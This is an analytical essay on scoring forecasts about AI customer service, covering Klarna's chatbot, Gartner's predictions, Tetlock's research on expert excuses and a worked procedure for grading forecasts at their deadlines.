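People often say, mistakenly, that Klarna laid off 700 customer service workers. *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna laid off 700 workers"; Chum, 2026) repeated the claim in August 2026. The 700 was an estimate of work, and the agents were employed by other companies. Klarna did lay off about 800 of its own staff in 2022, but Siemiatkowski told CBS News that none of them were customer service agents and that people had confused the two events. The similar numbers probably added to the confusion. TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* put the 2022 layoffs at 700 and said in its headline that they were unconnected to the chatbot.

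Siemiatkowski's later claim that "nobody lost their job" is also hard to verify. He said the agents moved to other clients of the same suppliers, which together employed 200,000 people. That is plausible for most of the agents, but only the suppliers would know what happened to each one.

The claim that Klarna left its customers with no human to talk to is also false. Klarna said in its 2024 announcement that they could still choose a live agent. A third of chats didn't go to the AI, and the chatbot passed Orosz to a person within minutes. Other customers may have found it harder to reach someone. ITPro warns that Klarna's "VIP" plan could make people struggle to get past a chatbot first.

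Some coverage gets the timeline wrong. CX Dive (2025) wrote in November that Klarna's AI was doing the work of 853 agents, up from 700 "in the beginning of the year". The 700 figure dates from February 2024, so the growth took about twice as long as the article implies.

### Four forecasts, scored separately

The table lists four forecasts that a critic could have made in February 2024, each with a deadline of the end of 2025. Choosing their wording after the event would be unfair when scoring a real forecaster, but here it helps to sort the evidence.

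| Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Collapse: Klarna withdraws the chatbot, or it handles less than a third of chats | Failed |
| Human hiring: Klarna recruits new people to answer customers | Came true, on a very small scale |
| Lower quality: customers with the same kind of problem get worse help than in 2023 | Impossible to judge from public data |
| No savings: the chatbot doesn't reduce what Klarna spends on service | Probably failed |

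The collapse forecast is the easiest to score. The chatbot was still handling two-thirds of chats in May 2025 and doing more work in November. Klarna kept growing, from 93 million customers in May 2025 to 114 million active customers that November and 122 million a year later. Klarna cited 150 million consumers in its 2024 announcement, but it probably counted them differently, so the lower 2025 figure doesn't mean 57 million people left. Customer numbers are weak evidence about service, though, because shoppers choose Klarna at the checkout and many never need help.

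A critic could reply that Klarna, like Alibaba, gave its AI plenty of human support, since more than 2,000 agents remained to take the difficult cases. To know how close the service came to trouble, an outsider would need Klarna's hourly waiting times for a human and the share of AI chats that agents had to take over.

The hiring forecast came true as soon as the first two agents started work. If it had required Klarna to restore a tenth of the 700 jobs, it couldn't be judged, because Klarna hasn't said how many people the scheme employs. The new agents were meant to replace outsourced workers, not the AI, though critics can fairly point out that Klarna was still recruiting in 2026 and that its chief executive now considers human contact essential. If Klarna hired 200 of its customers as agents and a supplier withdrew 200 of its own, Klarna would have taken no work back from the chatbot.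 Tracking the total hours worked by human agents per 10,000 contacts since 2023, whoever employed them, would show whether people had regained any of that work.

Klarna is also a doubtful example of the rehiring Gartner forecast. The company has credited AI with shrinking its workforce, but the customer service jobs it cut were at suppliers, and it told Ivanova that the new agents were freelancers. Apart from taking on these agents, Klarna was still not replacing employees who left. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski expected the workforce to fall from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year. Mitchell still put it at more than 3,000 in February 2026, so this forecast also seemed to be behind schedule.

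### Did the quality fall?

The best evidence that Klarna's service got worse is the admission of its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski. Klarna was hoping to sell shares to the public, so he had a reason to avoid bad news about its service. But he was also introducing a new human service, and criticising the old arrangement was a natural way to promote it.

Two analysts also told CX Dive that customers had been unhappy. Kate Leggett of Forrester said they complained that the AI's answers were generic and that it couldn't handle complicated questions. She called Klarna "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment". Julie Geller of Info-Tech Research Group said customers were frustrated by limited access to human help. Neither gave a count of complaints or compared them with those from before the launch. Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges* nevertheless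 presents the decline in quality as a fact.

Klarna's best reply is that it measured satisfaction and, in its report for the first quarter of 2025, claimed "no drop in consumer satisfaction" after introducing the chatbot. It has also consistently reported fewer repeat inquiries. Orosz's test supports the narrower claim that the chatbot gave accurate answers to simple questions. But as at Salesforce, equal satisfaction scores are weaker evidence that the AI matches human agents when it gets the easier chats.

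If Siemiatkowski meant that the outsourced human service was poor, critics were wrong to treat his words as an admission about AI. But Klarna's preferred comparison between its chatbot and human agents would also be weaker evidence of the chatbot's quality, because a badly run human service is a low standard to match.

Klarna's chief executive said quality fell, so some decline seems more likely than not, but there is no good public evidence of how large it was or how much the chatbot contributed. To settle this, Klarna would have to report satisfaction scores and repeat contacts for each type of request, before and after January 2024. It would also have to separate the chats that the AI finished, those it passed on and those that people handled from the start.

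Klarna may already have much of the data it needs to estimate how often its AI makes serious mistakes. It told investors that it inspects about 5,000 customer interactions in detail every week, though it didn't say how many are service chats. Even if only a tenth are, that would be 26,000 a year, which is enough for such an estimate.

### Did the chatbot save money?

The newsletter Fintech Takes found a reason for doubt in the prospectus that Klarna filed before selling shares. The company's spending on customer service and operations fell 16% before the chatbot launched, from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023. It fell another 15% in 2024, to $203 million, with the chatbot in use, so the launch didn't speed up the decline.

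The $37 million drop in 2024 is measured against the previous year's spending, while the $40 million that Klarna had projected was measured against a budget, so the drop does not confirm the projection. The spending also includes operations other than customer service.

Klarna's spending on customer service and operations rose to $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, from $42 million a year earlier, according to CX Dive. Leggett wondered how much of the reported saving had to do with looking good before the share sale.

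There is still a strong case that the chatbot saved money. Klarna may have made its easiest cuts in 2023, in which case spending would have fallen more slowly in 2024 without a new source of savings. Human agents were also already using an AI assistant in 2023, before the chatbot took over some of their chats. Wayt, in *Klarna's AI Savings*, saw some evidence in the accounts for the first nine months of 2024 that AI was helping. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, spending rose by 19% but the number of active customers rose by 32%, so the cost per active customer fell by about 10%, from 49 cents a quarter to 44.

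The forecast of no savings is therefore probably wrong, since a chatbot that handles two-thirds of chats would have to be very expensive, or send many customers back to human agents, to save nothing. The size of the saving is much less certain. Checking it would require the original 2024 budget, the suppliers' monthly invoices and the number of agent hours Klarna bought. It would also require the chatbot's running costs, including OpenAI's fees and the engineers' pay, because Klarna's $60 million may be the saving before those costs.

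## Returning to a forecast when its date arrives

Most forecasts about AI customer service pass their deadline without anyone checking them. Klarna's prediction that its chatbot would add $40 million to its 2024 profit got unusual scrutiny because the company later had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares.

### Why few people look back

Reporters have a story when a chatbot misleads customers, but nothing to write about when a year passes without that happening. In *2010: The Year in Failed Predictions*, the journalist Gardner (2010) summed up the pundit's position as "Heads, I win. Tails, you forget". The blog post *Hits, Misses, and Delusions* (2010) quotes him as saying that experts happily tell reporters about their successes but leave reporters to find the misses.

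Critics of automation can look much more accurate than they are if reporters are more likely to revisit predictions that came true. Suppose critics predict failures at 20 companies, and four happen. If reporters return to all four but to only two of the other 16, readers will see critics who were right four times out of six. Companies benefit in a similar way when they announce the savings targets they hit and keep quiet about the rest.

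The data may also have disappeared or changed by the deadline, as when Klarna switched from counting conversations to counting "errands". An analyst who makes a four-year forecast may well have lost interest in it or left the job by then.

### How experts defend a missed forecast

Even when someone checks a forecast, the forecaster may not accept the result. Philip Tetlock studied this in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). The project ran for almost 20 years, according to Collins's review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The experts typically rated the chances of three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

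The experts' forecasts were barely more accurate than giving each outcome the same chance. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, they were usually less accurate than simple rules that extended recent trends, and the experts with the biggest media profiles tended to do worse. Collins points out that the experts probably gave many of their answers without much thought, with little at stake.

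Tetlock called experts who relied on one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who combined many ideas "foxes". The foxes forecast better and were more willing to change their minds. According to *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's review of Tetlock's book, hedgehogs changed their views after a wrong forecast by only 19% of the amount that probability theory requires, and foxes by 59%. After a correct forecast, the figures were 80% for hedgehogs and 60% for foxes.

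The hedgehogs' lopsided updating can make them more confident when they shouldn't be. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory, and something happens that was four times as likely if the theory is wrong as if it is right. The expert's confidence should fall to 50%, but a typical hedgehog's would fall only to 74%. If the next event then favours the theory by the same factor, the two events should cancel out and return the expert to 80%, but the hedgehog would end up at about 88%.

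LeCompte lists seven defences the experts used. They said the test was unfair, an outside shock had intervened, the event almost happened, it would still happen later, nobody could have predicted it, they had erred in the safer direction, or they had been unlucky. They made these excuses even though Tetlock had promised them anonymity, so the public would never learn who had been wrong.

They also applied the defences unevenly. Collins reports that experts often asked for credit for near misses, but almost none offered it to rivals. They remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been, and other people's as less accurate.

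### When the excuse is a fair one

Some of these defences are occasionally right, and when they are, the forecaster's theory may still be correct. But the forecast has failed if the event didn't happen by the deadline.

The defense that a forecast was "just off on timing" is fair if the forecaster said in advance how likely a later failure was, but much weaker if they first mention the later date after the earlier one has passed. Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs said that the questions covered too short a period for their long-term trends to show. But their ideologies conflicted, so most of them would have to be wrong in the long term too.

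It is fair to say "it almost happened" if someone measured how close the outcome came to the prediction. If a critic predicted that repeat contacts would rise by five percentage points and they rose by 4.8, the critic was nearly right about the service. A judge who takes this into account should also remember that a rise of 5.1 points would have been a narrow success. Tetlock tried giving partial credit for near misses, and LeCompte reports that the hedgehogs caught up with the foxes only when the adjustments were implausibly large.

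A forecaster can fairly blame a missed forecast on changed conditions if the forecast named the condition, or if the change had nothing to do with what the forecaster claimed to understand. For example, if a retailer goes bankrupt for unrelated reasons, a critic who predicted long queues there hasn't learned much from the outcome. The release of a new AI model is usually too foreseeable to count as such a change.

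Forecasters who say they erred in the safer direction are confusing a forecast with advice. A company with a 5% chance of losing $1 million in an outage would be sensible to spend $20,000 to prevent the loss, but that doesn't justify telling its managers that the outage is likely.

Forecasts made with 90% confidence should fail one time in ten, so bad luck is a reasonable explanation for one miss. If the forecasts were independent and each had a 90% chance of being right, four misses out of ten would happen only about 1% of the time, which makes luck a poor explanation.

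### Companies that explain away bad results

Managers make the same excuses as political experts, but they can often test them much better by using their contact records. Suppose the satisfaction score for a retailer's AI chats falls from 80% to 70% after a storm delays thousands of parcels. If the storm is to blame, customers who asked human agents about late parcels should be less satisfied too. If their score fell from 82% to 73%, the storm probably explains most of the drop in the AI's score, but if it fell only to 81%, the manager needs another explanation.

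A manager who blames "teething troubles" should say when they will end. Otherwise the manager can keep using the excuse until the company replaces the AI, and then use it again for the new one. Even a stated date may be far too early. Klarna's chief executive admitted to promising in three months what would probably take three years.

The Commonwealth Bank cut 45 jobs, then reversed the decision and admitted an error. It would have struggled to argue that conditions had changed after the cuts, because the union says its members could already see calls rising. The reversal is therefore more informative than a vague reference to "market conditions" would have been.

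Good results need the same check. A chatbot's score might rise because the company had a quiet month with few late parcels, and managers have little reason to bring this up.

### Gartner's $80 billion forecast

In August 2022, Gartner (2022) predicted that conversational AI, such as chatbots and voice bots, would reduce contact-centre labour costs by $80 billion. It also expected AI to automate 10% of agent interactions by 2026, up from 1.6%. These forecasts of success deserve the same scrutiny as the critics' forecasts.

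Nobody appears to have published a measurement of either. The deadline is also unclear, because Gartner's headline put the saving "in 2026" but its text put it "by 2026". The headline suggests one year's saving, which nobody could calculate until 2027. The text could also mean a total over several years, which would be much easier to reach.

The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. Gartner estimated that there were 17 million agents worldwide. Automating a tenth of their interactions would replace the work of about 1.7 million people, so a one-year saving of $80 billion would be about $47,000 per person, far more than a typical agent in Manila earns. Gartner may have included time that AI saves on contacts people still handle, or savings from several years. Either way, one forecast could come true without the other.

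Measuring the saving would require an estimate of what companies around the world would have paid their agents without AI. The share of automated interactions is easier to define, but Gartner defined it loosely, writing that AI can automate "all or part" of an interaction, such as collecting a customer's name, policy number and reason for calling. The Commonwealth Bank's voice bot, which verified callers, would meet this definition even when an agent handled the rest of the call. By that definition, the forecast that one in ten interactions would be automated has probably come true.

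It is less clear whether AI now finishes one in ten interactions by itself. Gartner found in 2026 that 7% of customers had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest service contact. That is below one in ten, but it is a share of all contacts, including some that would never have needed an agent. If only half of all contacts would otherwise have gone to agents, including all the chatbot ones, the 7% would be 14% of the agents' work. Some chatbot users must also have ended up with a person, so the share that AI finished by itself would be lower.

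If its forecasts turn out to be wrong, Gartner can point to obstacles it named in advance. Its analyst Daniel O'Connell told CIO Dive (2022) that companies' data were scattered across old systems, and that automation would be very difficult in complicated settings such as healthcare. He expected the supply of skilled workers and the technology to improve over the next decade. Naming these obstacles early is better than discovering them afterwards, but O'Connell didn't say how much conditions would have to improve by 2026, so Gartner could use the obstacles to excuse almost any result.

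If the forecasts were right, Gartner may have been lucky. It made them three months before ChatGPT came out, when it expected companies to need costly specialists in older language technology. Large language models then made automation much easier. Changed conditions can explain a successful forecast as well as a failed one, though forecasters seldom use them to explain a success.

### The "death by AI" forecast

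Gartner's other forecast due in 2026 is that "death by AI" legal claims will exceed a certain number by the end of the year, but Gartner has given two different figures for that number.

SiliconANGLE's *Gartner predicts AI will upend job markets* (2025) reported the forecast on the morning of its release, 21 October 2025, and gave the number as 1,000. Gartner (2025) issued the same predictions in Australia the next day, also with the number as 1,000. By July 2026, the version on Gartner's own website (2025) gave the number as 2,000 but still carried the original date. Another prediction, about the share of payments that will carry programmable conditions by 2030, had also changed.

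| Version | "Death by AI" claims | Programmable payments |
|---|---|---|
| SiliconANGLE, 21 October 2025 | 1,000 | 22% |
| Gartner's Australian release, 22 October 2025 | 1,000 | 22% |
| Gartner's website in July 2026, dated 21 October 2025 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Gartner's insurance release, 2 April 2026 | 2,000 | Not mentioned |

The number 1,000 almost certainly came first. If Gartner's website had shown 2,000 from the start, SiliconANGLE and the Australian release would both have had to use the same outdated draft.

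Gartner doesn't seem to have announced the change. Its web page has no correction notice, and when Gartner (2026) repeated the forecast in a release about AI insurance, it didn't mention the earlier number. Raising the number from 1,000 to 2,000 made the forecast harder to meet, and Gartner may have done it because it saw claims rising faster than it expected. If the true number turns out to be 1,500, the original forecast will have been right and the revised one wrong, so a judge should score them separately. The judge should also date the 2,000 version to April 2026 unless Gartner can show that it is older.

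There also seems to be no public count of the claims, and Gartner's April release doesn't give the number so far. If 40 families join one lawsuit, that could count as one claim or 40. A lawyer's letter that leads to a private settlement might count too, although outsiders would never see it. It is also unclear whether the total includes claims from before October 2025.

An incomplete count could prove the forecast right but not wrong. Finding 2,001 claims in American courts alone would be enough, but if a researcher found only 300, the rest could be in countries whose court records are hard to search. In early December 2026 the forecast was still open, with less than four weeks left, and its deadline will probably pass without a reliable verdict.

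The number of claims will be weak evidence about customer service, because the forecast covers all kinds of AI. SiliconANGLE's examples are accidents involving autonomous vehicles and flawed medical recommendations. A claim is also only an allegation that AI caused a death. Gartner separately predicted that a company's chatbot would kill a customer by 2027. One death would fulfill that prediction, but only if bad information from the chatbot caused it, so lawsuits about cars wouldn't count, however many there were.

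### Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts

Some forecasters publicly return to their own predictions. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the general public and "superforecasters", who have the best records at predicting world events. Todd also scored his own forecasts, including several he made for a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025.

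| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

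Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He had given a range for each of his own panel forecasts, and by his count three results fell within the range and two were far above it. He also reports giving AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by December 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by its AI agents to one of those problems, so Todd's Brier score for that forecast is 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1.

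The review is strong because Todd separates the panel forecasts from looser statements in an article he wrote in March 2025, and because he explains his errors. For example, he had often guessed halfway between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one.

But Todd scored many forecasts before their deadlines, which makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. A forecast that AI would score 32% by December is too low once AI scores 94% in September. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may be too high, but nobody can be sure until the year ends. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and he had argued publicly that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he had some stake in progress being fast.

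By contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in its survey were mostly close to the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The main exception was a cybersecurity test, where the forecasts were 20 percentage points too low.

Todd is also lenient about timing, writing that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades forecasts strictly by their deadlines. By mid-August, only one of its five settled forecasts had come true, and heads of AI companies had made three of the four that failed. The ledger picks the "loudest" predictions, so its forecasters may be unusually overconfident. Still, a year's delay matters a great deal to a call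 centre that has already dismissed its agents.

None of the measures in the table covers customer service. An AI system can become much better at maths while the company using it still gives it an outdated refund policy.

### A procedure for returning to a forecast

A company or a critic could run a proper review by keeping a short written entry for each forecast, with its exact wording, date, probability and judging criteria. They should also save a copy of the original announcement, since Gartner's number changed and Klarna deleted its press release. Forecasters may also misremember what was said.

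The entry should name a judge who has no stake in the result, and a deputy in case the judge leaves. The judge should promise to publish the verdict even if the predicted failure didn't happen. A fixed date makes that promise easier to keep. The State of AI Report, for example, grades its forecasts every year, and will grade the nine in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) next year.

Before the deadline, the judge should review the forecast on set dates, even if there is no news. The forecaster can change the probability at each review, but the old one stays in the entry. Early verdicts should be provisional unless later events can't reverse them. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster returned to ten predictions five months early. The forecaster had assumed that one of them had clearly failed, but found that the result was more ambiguous.

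The entry also needs an expiry date and a rule for what happens if the company replaces its AI. The expiry date falls after the deadline so that the judge has time to collect evidence. The judge closes the entry on that date, even if the only possible verdict is "void".

Here is a completed entry for the imaginary retailer that replaced 400 of its 1,000 agents. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
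|---|---|
| Forecast | In December 2028 the retailer will have at least 20% more staff answering customers, for every 10,000 contacts, than in December 2027 |
| Date and probability | 1 June 2027, 30% |
| Judge | The outside auditor, or a named colleague if the auditor leaves |
| Review, 31 January 2028 | The December 2027 figure was 6.0 full-time equivalents, so the forecast needs at least 7.2 |
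| Review, 31 July 2028 | The retailer is advertising 60 jobs for agents. The critic raises the probability to 45% |
| If the AI changes | The forecast still applies. The auditor records the date of the change |
| Void if | The retailer withholds its records or goes out of business |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2029 |
| Verdict | Failed. The December 2028 figure was 7.0, an increase of 17% |

The critic could fairly call this close, and the auditor has recorded the 17% so that readers can see it. But the verdict is still "failed". If the retailer hires another 30 agents in January 2029, the critic can't count them towards this forecast, but can enter a new forecast with a later deadline.
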